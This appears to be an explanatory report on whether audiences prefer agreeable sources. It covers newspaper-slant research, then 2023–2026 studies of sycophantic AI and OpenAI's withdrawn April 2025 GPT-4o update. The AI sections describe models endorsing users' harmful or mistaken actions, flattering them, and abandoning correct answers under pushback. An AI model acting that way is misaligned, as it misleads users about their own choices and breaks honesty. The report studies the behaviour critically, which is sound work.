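The second row of the table is the best evidence of a taste for confirmation. Those Biden voters thought the newsletter much less accurate, yet the fall in their sign-ups was too small to distinguish from zero. The last row is weaker evidence because Trump voters barely lowered their rating of the newsletter's accuracy after an omission that suited them, as quality inference would predict. They may have kept subscribing because they still thought it accurate.

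Because perceived accuracy and perceived slant both changed, Chopra and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each mattered. In the model, a reader's inclination to subscribe depends on

α × (perceived accuracy) + β × (perceived lean towards the reader's own side),

plus a constant and a random element, with both perceptions measured in standard deviations. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used only the differences in perception that came from the random assignment. The estimates were 0.241 for α and 0.345 for β. Accuracy therefore received about 41 per cent of the total weight, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

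The second row of the table illustrates these weights. Among Biden voters who learned of a left-leaning omission, the fall in perceived accuracy reduced the newsletter's appeal by about 0.17, while its perceived lean towards their side raised it by about 0.11. Among those who learned of a right-leaning omission, the fall in perceived accuracy reduced its appeal by about 0.22, and its perceived lean reduced it by about another 0.29.

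The estimates are imprecise, particularly for Trump voters, who could place almost any weight on accuracy, from none to all. In an unplanned analysis by Chopra and colleagues, Biden voters without a college degree seemed to want news almost entirely to confirm their beliefs, while those with a degree weighed accuracy and confirmation more evenly.

Readers might also accept an omission because they want an editor to pick out the facts that matter to them. Chopra and colleagues asked 388 people why they thought the *Herald* had reported as it did. Of those who had learned of an omission, 54 per cent mentioned political bias and only 2 per cent mentioned selecting the facts that matter to readers. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can't always report their own motives.

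A bigger doubt is whether the result applies outside politics. One voter's mistake about the minimum wage has almost no effect on that voter. Chopra and colleagues expect readers to care more about accuracy when being misinformed would hurt them, as with financial news, but they did not test this. The mayor seems closer to the voter than to someone reading financial news, because most of the cost of a wrong pension forecast would fall on other people after she had left office.

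### Whether readers or owners set the slant

Even if audiences prefer agreement, publishers may not cater to it. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether American newspapers match their political slant to their readers' views. They found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times, while Democrats said "estate tax" 195 times and Republicans said it 46 times. They then counted 1,000 such phrases in the news coverage of over 400 daily papers and scored each paper by which party's language it resembled.

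Gentzkow and Shapiro found that, within the same city or county, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in the more Republican postal districts and left-leaning newspapers in the more Democratic ones. The newspapers' slant also followed the politics of their markets. Differences between readers accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in slant, and differences between owners for about 4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than other newspapers once the researchers allowed for where they were published and how their readers voted.

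Readers' politics may account for more of the variation in slant than the 20 per cent figure suggests. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63 per cent of the variation in their slant score is measurement error. If so, readers' politics would account for about half of the real variation.

The average newspaper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money. Moving one standard deviation away from that slant would have reduced its profit before fixed costs by about 18 per cent, although this estimate has a wide margin of error.

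Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. They predicted each market's politics from how often its people had gone to church between 1972 and 1998, which the local paper is unlikely to have affected much, and found a similar relationship. Stories from the papers' Washington bureaus also followed the politics of readers back home, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply due to local journalists sharing their neighbours' opinions.

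The slant score compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting, so it can't show that any paper was misleading. It also combines coverage of many subjects, so it could miss interference by owners on the few where their own money is at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it.

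These results support the second premise of the market argument, that companies can detect a preference for agreement and supply it. They provide less evidence for the third, that competition passes the preference on, because nearly all local newspaper markets in the United States were monopolies, so most papers leaned towards their readers' views without competition from a local rival.

### Why a source that wants to be trusted slants its reports

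Publishers would have a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs even if readers cared only about accuracy. In the mayor's example, a source gains trust by reporting R and loses it by reporting L. A mediocre source that finds evidence for L, and knows that she is unlikely to learn the truth soon, is therefore tempted to report R. Prendergast's treasurer faced a similar temptation, but he wanted a bonus, while this source wants a reputation for accuracy.

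*Media Bias and Reputation* assumes that excellent sources always tell the truth. If mediocre sources always reported R, an L report could only come from an excellent source, and L would become the more trusted answer. Mediocre sources therefore suppress some of their L findings and publish the rest.

The size of this slant is easiest to see if the mayor is instead 70 per cent sure of R and a mediocre source is right 80 per cent of the time. If she were 80 per cent sure and the mediocre source were right only 60 per cent of the time, a source that shared her starting belief would still think R more likely after finding evidence for L. Gentzkow and Shapiro exclude that case because reporting R would then be the source's honest opinion.

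An honest mediocre source would report R 62 per cent of the time, while an excellent one would do so 70 per cent of the time. If the mayor never learns the truth, the mediocre source does best to imitate the excellent one by reporting R more often. Write *θ* for the mayor's confidence in R and *π* for the mediocre source's accuracy. The share of its L findings that the source turns into R is

(2*θ* − 1)(1 − *π*) / [*θ*(1 − *π*) + (1 − *θ*)*π*].

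When *θ* is 0.7 and *π* is 0.8, the share is about 21 per cent. The source then reports R 70 per cent of the time, and neither report changes the mayor's opinion of the source. The share rises as the mayor becomes more certain and falls as the source becomes more accurate.

This may benefit nobody, since the mayor gets worse information and the source has a less valuable product to sell. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that, when excellent sources are rare, requiring every source to report its findings honestly could leave sellers better off and customers no worse off. But a mediocre source that became honest on its own would lose trust each time it delivered bad news.

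#### When audiences learn the truth

Feedback weakens the incentive to slant, because a source that reports R against its own evidence may be caught. With the numbers above, suppose the mayor starts with even odds on the source's quality, and the source shares her 70 per cent belief in R and values each extra point of trust equally. The source reports honestly as long as the chance that she will learn the truth is above about 38 per cent. Below that level, it slants more as the chance falls.

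Gentzkow and Shapiro find little slant where audiences soon learn the truth. When American weather forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. *New York Times* sports editors did not generally favour New York's football teams in their predictions between 1994 and 2000. After allowing for the betting odds, they picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. Fans would presumably enjoy reading that their team will win, so this is some evidence that audiences don't simply want pleasant news, although readers who bet on the games would want accurate predictions.

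Financial analysts are more optimistic about companies whose earnings are harder to predict. This also fits the theory, because mistakes about such companies are harder to detect. But analysts may instead be flattering those companies to get inside information, as the researcher who found the pattern believes. Feedback on long-term advice also arrives slowly, a further problem that a later section covers.

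#### When independent rivals can check a report

Competitors can also supply feedback. In the model, one outlet publishes a story first, and the others then learn the truth and publish their own reports. The more outlets there are, the more likely a reader is to see a second report. Independently owned outlets report the truth to protect their own reputations. The first outlet expects this, so it slants its story less, and with enough independent rivals it doesn't slant the story at all.

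If one company owns all the outlets and readers judge them together, a contradiction between outlets would reveal that the owner is mediocre. A mediocre owner therefore has every outlet confirm the first report, even when it is false, so adding outlets doesn't change the slant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this prediction against local television coverage of the 2000 presidential election in 58 American markets. Where more stations broadcast local news, speaking time was split more evenly between George W. Bush and Al Gore. One extra station was associated with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation in their measure of imbalance, and adjusting for region, population and income hardly changed this result. This is only a correlation, and equal speaking time isn't the same as accurate reporting.

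Competition between outlets doesn't guarantee honesty, even in theory. In a model where the audience contains two groups with opposite beliefs and each reader sees only one report, each outlet may serve one group and slant its reports towards that group's beliefs. The same model also has outcomes in which the outlets report honestly to everyone, and it doesn't determine which outcome will occur. Strong enough feedback removes the slanted outcome. In other models, audiences enjoy agreement for its own sake, and competition makes slant worse. A later section compares these models.

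### What more information can correct

If people choose agreeable sources because they think those sources are more accurate, better information about accuracy should change their choices. A reader can reasonably infer from her own beliefs that a source that agrees with her is more accurate, but she will choose the wrong source whenever those beliefs are false. Once she sees which source was right, she can correct the mistake without becoming more tolerant of bad news.

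Readers who want agreement would still want it after learning that a source leaves out relevant facts. In a study by Chopra and colleagues, Biden voters who learned that the *Herald* had omitted a fact helpful to Republicans rated the newsletter as less accurate, but many still wanted it. Telling such readers about the omission again would probably achieve little.

Suppose Birch's maker gave the mayor an audited record showing that Birch's forecasts were better than Alder's. She should switch to Birch if she had renewed Alder's contract because she took its agreement for competence, but if she had renewed it for comfort, she could believe the record and still keep Alder. Most people probably have some of both motives. If she weighed them as the voters in Chopra and colleagues' study did, Birch would have to seem about 1.4 standard deviations more accurate to offset each standard deviation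 by which Alder seemed to lean further towards her view.

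## How users rate AI that agrees with them

Agreement might appeal more in an AI adviser than in a newspaper, because a newspaper prints the same article for every reader, while an AI model can give each user a different answer, often about the user's own conduct or plans. Researchers have tested the appeal of agreeable AI by giving people more and less agreeable versions of the same model and asking which they would use again.

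Two large experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, people trusted agreeable AI more, rated it more highly and became more certain that they were right. In the other, people slightly disliked extra agreement, and talking to an ordinary chatbot moved their decisions away from their initial inclinations.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "social sycophancy", first measured how often AI models side with people who ask for advice. They gave 11 models 3,027 questions about personal matters that human advisers had already answered, mostly on Reddit and occasionally in advice columns. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the person had done or meant to do. Among answers that took a clear position, the human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, compared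 with an average of 87 per cent for the models.

On these questions, the models endorsed people's actions more than twice as often as the human advisers did, a gap of 48 percentage points. The published abstract reports that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. A 49 per cent increase on the human rate of 39 per cent would give only about 58 per cent.

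The 49 appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps across several sets of prompts. One set was 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate is zero by construction. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of those on which they took a position.

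Most answers to the personal questions took no clear position, and the percentages exclude them. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers, most models still endorsed people's actions more often than the human advisers did, but the rates for two small models fell to about the human level.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such agreement affects people and whether they like it. In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each dispute, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. In one, someone announces a wife's pregnancy to the family at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read either a reply that sided with them or one that agreed with the Reddit users.

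In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. Both had instructions to be polite and empathic.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality than people who had talked to the critical version rated theirs. They trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale. The results for the imagined disputes were similar.

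In the live chats, the agreeable replies also left people 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50 per cent after agreeable advice.

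The live chats are a poor test of whether people reject a candid adviser, because the critical version condemned the user whatever the facts were. Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users who disliked its verdict were presumably in the right. The imagined disputes are a better test, because the critical reply at least matched the view of outside readers. People still preferred the agreeable reply there, even though they were defending somebody else's behaviour.

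Cheng and colleagues did not compare either version with a neutral one. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as support. They also gave the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 the live conversations up to each turn and collected their next replies. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did. The experiment therefore compared something like the AI already on sale with an AI that told users they had behaved badly. A company that sold the second kind would probably lose customers, but the experiment didn't test whether a company would gain any by making its AI more agreeable than it already is.

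### Agreement about economic decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a chatbot that was more agreeable than usual. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and shares, or choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after spending a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one with added instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

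The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic by the test suggested earlier for Alder, which is to ask the same question on behalf of people with opposite hopes. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given argument when it supported the user's leaning. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's side, compared with 77 per cent for the more agreeable version. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with 54 other models suggests that the ordinary version was typical of what companies sell.

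Even so, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number (more money sent, say) chose about 1.03 standard deviations more than those who leaned towards a lower one. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, each group had moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. In the three decisions that had only two options, random wavering alone can bring the groups together. Using participants' confidence instead of their actual choice in those decisions reduces the 0.22 estimate to 0.13.

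Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information as well as agreeing with them. For example, suppose a chatbot raises eight points about a decision, five in favour of the user's leaning and three against. If she had already thought of four of the points in favour and none of those against, she learns one new reason to go ahead and three to hold back. If a more agreeable chatbot raised six points in favour and two against, she would learn two new reasons on each side, and her leaning might well not change.

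The more agreeable version had no clear effect on choices compared with no chat, so the extra agreement cancelled most of the ordinary version's effect. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot than they did alone. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected.

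Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict these effects on people's choices. About 85 per cent correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to favour users' leanings, but 82 per cent wrongly expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring them closer together and that extra agreement would weaken this effect. Because the predictions were about choices, the experts' mistake isn't evidence of which chatbot people would like.

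After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. Participants knew this choice might be carried out, though it was for only 1 per cent of them. On five-point scales, they rated the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. On average, participants asked for the same chatbot about 65 per cent of the time, but they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so after using the more agreeable version.

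These differences are tiny. The margin of error on the 1.5-point fall runs from about three points to almost zero, so the finding is better described as no demand for extra agreement than as a dislike of it. Which model people used mattered more. Conlon and Schwardmann ran half the chats on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and people were 5.6 points more likely to want the newer one again.

Participants also seemed to want AI for its help. When they could discuss either the current decision or a later one with the chatbot, they chose the current one more often if it was complex or had a correct answer, and less often if it was a moral decision. We would expect this of people motivated by accuracy. It may also mean that people want an AI less for conflicts like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments than for some other questions.

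### How both results can be true

The two studies cover different parts of the range from critical to very agreeable AI. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people preferred an AI about as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot to a critical one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a very agreeable one. Both results make sense if people like an adviser more as it becomes more agreeable, but only up to a point.

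Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of agreeableness in one study, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy above agreement and judge the user's claims on their merits, while remaining respectful. The default version had no special instructions. A mildly agreeable version looked for reasons the user might be right and criticised gently, and a strongly agreeable one put agreement above accuracy.

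Naveed and Fain first ran standard tests on all four versions. Then 200 people each talked with one version about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on five-point scales.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
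|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Agreement increases with each row, but the ratings rise only once, between the accuracy-first version and the default. After that, they are too close to tell apart. Only about 50 people used each version, so the study could easily have missed a small rise or fall.

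The level of agreement users prefer may be far above what the evidence warrants. The default version accepted the user's framing half the time and did much worse than the accuracy-first version when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. If companies settled on the default version, they would have no commercial reason to build the strongly agreeable one, but the mayor could still be misled, because her adviser might start with a realistic 4 per cent and drift towards 7 as she objected.

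People might also prefer agreeable AI because they are used to it. Most users have learned what an AI model is like from products that already agree with them often, and people used to blunter models might prefer those. None of these experiments can separate a fixed preference for agreement from habit.

#### The topic and the comparison

The preferred level of agreement probably varies with the subject. Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending something they had already done to another person. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had only just formed their leaning, and little of their self-image depended on whether they sent a stranger $1 or $2. That study did include moral decisions, and the ordinary chatbot had about the same effect on them. But deciding how generous to be threatens people's self-image less than hearing that they have been selfish. Conlon and Schwardmann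 accept that agreement may do more harm where a person's identity is involved.

Before the mayor made her promise, she might have used an AI much as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did. Now a no from the AI would mean she was wrong to make the promise, so she is closer to someone asking whether to apologise.

The claims about harm also rest on different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot with people who used none. Cheng and colleagues had no such group, so they can't tell whether agreeable AI made people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, or whether critical AI made them more willing. Both studies still found that the more agreeable version left people closer to their original positions.

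#### Manner and content

People may prefer agreeable AI partly because it is polite. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from politeness, and their accuracy-first version scored lowest on respect, which suggests that its manner put people off. If so, a more tactful version could recover some of the lost approval without being less accurate.

An AI's manner can't fully explain people's preference for agreement, though. Cheng and colleagues gave both of their live chatbots the same instructions to be polite and empathic, and people still preferred the one that took their side. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also compared a warm, informal style with a neutral, machine-like one. Style made little difference to ratings, except for a small interaction with agreement in ratings of how moral the AI was.

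Warmth and agreement may work against each other. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. Agreement combined with a very friendly manner can look insincere, so a company's most persuasive agreeable adviser might be one with a fairly reserved manner.

### Comfort or apparent quality

As with news, a user may return to an agreeable AI because it is pleasant, or because its agreement makes it seem competent.

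For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants each describe a personal situation and talk briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. One version affirmed their views, one challenged them, and one was neutral. Because GPT-4o tends to agree even without instructions to do so, Ibrahim and colleagues passed each of the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language. All three versions had identical instructions on tone.

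When participants chose the version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, and they were more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that it was easier to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

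Users seem to want comfort from the agreeable AI and to know that this is what they are getting. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeable or the neutral version. Those who used the agreeable version felt they had received more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths, but not more information. If they had taken its agreement as a sign that it was better informed, their information ratings should have been higher too.

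Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study made a similar inference, rating the agreeable replies as higher in quality and the AI as more capable. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, people considered the agreeable and critical versions equally objective. This may be partly because models often express agreement in measured, academic language. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model described this as unconventional but apparently rooted in a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

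The different comparisons may explain much of this disagreement. Users have little reason to doubt the competence of a neutral AI, which contradicts nobody, but a critical AI contradicts them about events that they witnessed and it didn't. If an AI reads one paragraph about how a woman treated her sister and tells the woman she behaved badly, she has some grounds for thinking that it misunderstood. Some of the lower quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could therefore be sensible inferences about the AI's competence.

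In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Agreement raised the ratings in both groups, and it changed people's views of the dispute as much in one group as in the other. People who thought a human had written the advice rated it higher and were more willing to return for more.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, about 45 per cent of participants preferred one of the two versions that did not affirm them. The topics were personal, and one might expect people to want comfort most on such topics. So a less agreeable adviser does seem to have customers, though they are a minority when everyone has to pick one version.

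### Users who notice and object

People don't reward the same qualities in AI that they ask for in the abstract. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey that asked people which values they wanted in AI, and respondents mentioned truthfulness most often. Some users do complain when AI isn't truthful.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied these complaints on Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum. They searched for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They then read a selection closely to see how users noticed agreement and responded to it.

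Many users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases of praise at the start of an answer. Others tested for it by submitting work they knew was poor, asking the same question with a different slant, pretending to be somebody else, or comparing ChatGPT's answer with those of Claude and Gemini. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. The same user instructed it to challenge faulty reasoning, and also described switching to Grok and preferring its bluntness.

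Noshin and colleagues found that users responded in several ways short of leaving ChatGPT. Some gave it standing instructions to be critical, or worded their questions so as not to reveal the answer they hoped for. Some skipped over its compliments, and others stopped using it for personal matters. One user had been confident about a project because of ChatGPT's praise, but abandoned the project after realising that the praise was worthless.

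Other users welcomed the same behaviour. People dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health said ChatGPT's affirmation helped them, and a mental-health practitioner defended it as a way of supporting people in distress. Noshin and colleagues roughly estimated, by counting words, that positive feelings appeared in about 10 per cent of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9 per cent. People who post about sycophancy on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users, so these figures can't show how common either view is among users generally. They do suggest that a company that removed the affirmation would get complaints from users who valued it.

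Many of the objections were to flattery, which is easier to notice and remove than a slanted answer. A company could stop its chatbot from praising every question, and the chatbot could still tell the mayor that her fund will earn 7 per cent. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted how a chatbot affected people's choices better than flattery did. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI were affected no differently from anyone else. Users who dislike compliments may therefore wrongly feel protected against agreeable advice.

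A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is studying both flattery and slanted answers. As described by LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, in which the answer moves towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, meaning flattery, reassurance and tone. They plan to vary both kinds in the AI's answers and measure how much users' opinions shift and how good their decisions are. They will also ask users how confident they were beforehand and how far they recognise the sycophancy. They want to know whether the best level of sycophancy differs between users, such as a nervous new employee and an experienced manager. LaMontagne reports no results yet.

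The most useful comparison for the question of markets would be between a chatbot that kindly gives the mayor a forecast of 4 per cent and one that gives her 7 per cent without praise. If people preferred the first, companies could compete on manner without changing the forecast.

### Why ratings are not purchases

A company's income depends on whether users keep paying for months or years, and none of these studies measured that. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't give them the chance to do so. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose a chatbot for one more short conversation. After three turns, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants named the chatbot they would like to continue with. No participants paid for the AI, and nearly all came from the same online research platform.

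Ibrahim and colleagues ran the study closest to ordinary use, which lasted three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and asked those with an AI to discuss personal topics with it 12 times. Throughout the study, users of the agreeable AI found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs and felt better after using it, and their sense that it understood them grew. They had a weaker preference than users of the neutral AI for taking personal problems to friends or family instead of the AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 5.7.

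But these people had not chosen their AI, could not switch to another, and received a bonus for finishing. About 84 per cent of those with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and drop-out did not differ significantly between the groups. That might mean people tolerate being challenged, or only that they wanted the bonus. Ibrahim and colleagues also picked topics on which the user was likely to be considering something unwise, so the gap between the versions may be wider than in everyday use.

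Even a small preference for agreeable advisers could matter commercially if it persisted. Suppose an agreeable adviser keeps 97 per cent of its subscribers each month and a candid one keeps 95 per cent. Of every 100 people who sign up, the agreeable adviser still has 48 after two years and the candid one has 29. The candid adviser would have the same advantage if its retention rate were the higher one. Most of these experiments are too small to detect a difference of two percentage points a month.

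Real customers also weigh things that the experiments held constant, such as price and what else the AI can do. The preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was nearly four times as large as the penalty for extra agreement, so a company with a clearly better model could probably be more candid than its rivals without losing customers. In most of the experiments, people gave their ratings within minutes, before they could find out whether the advice was good.

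## How user approval shapes the AI that companies release

AI companies learn what users like long before anyone cancels a subscription. Suppose a thousand officials ask Alder about their pension funds, and those who hear 7 per cent click the thumbs-up button slightly more often than those who hear 4. Alder's maker can train its next model on those clicks. It can then test several versions on small groups of users and release the one they return to most. Over time it will give most weight to whichever of these measures brings in money. Users' slight preference for agreement could affect the model at every step.

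### From ratings to a reward

Companies commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People pick the better of two answers, many times over. The company trains a second model, the *preference model*, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. If raters tend to favour agreement, the chatbot learns to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this effect in the assistants of the time. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset belonging to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose an answer. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage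 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that persuasively agreed. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

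These raters judged answers to somebody else's question and could not look anything up. They had little reason to want comfort, so they probably couldn't tell which answer was right. Better-informed raters would solve that problem, but customers who rate answers to their own questions may have other motives. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer.

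A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), partly supports Schulman. The researchers worked at Meta, which sells AI products. They examined three sets of human ratings and judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The last column of the table shows how much more often the more agreeable answer won than the less agreeable one when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong.

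| Dataset | Who chose | How often the more agreeable answer won, when the two differed | Gap when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

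In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like a market, because its voters are ordinary users choosing between rival models. There, the gap was larger when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when they were right about a fact (+14.2 points). This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer an AI that takes their side in a conflict.

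Agreement can also enter training without any customer asking for it. Companies increasingly use AI models as judges, which need criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write marking schemes for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each scheme, and on an opposite scheme that played the value down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite schemes.

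That difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, a company could make its adviser more agreeable just by asking for a supportive one and letting an AI judge decide what "supportive" means.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that stage, but two kinds decreased when they instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers.

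### The April 2025 update

The best-documented case of user approval changing a product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

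An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal gives the 4 per cent pension forecast a score of 0.8 and the 7 per cent forecast 0.5, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

- 0.8 − 0.4*w* for the candid forecast
- 0.5 + 0.4*w* for the agreeable forecast.

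The candid forecast scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.375. If the company raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.4, training starts to push the model towards 7 per cent, even though users' preference for agreement hasn't changed.

#### Why OpenAI released it

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the update won approval. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some users, who preferred the answers of a version known internally as "HH" and were more likely to return to it daily.

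Before the launch, a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it seemed off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, and it chose the favourable user data over its testers' impressions.

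The previous section's experiments mostly relied on ratings and stated intentions, so HH is valuable evidence that real users returned more often to a more agreeable product. However, the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and gave it fresher data, and people may have returned for those reasons. OpenAI's teams later investigated and blamed the update's agreeableness on the weight that training had given to conversations users liked.

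#### Why OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

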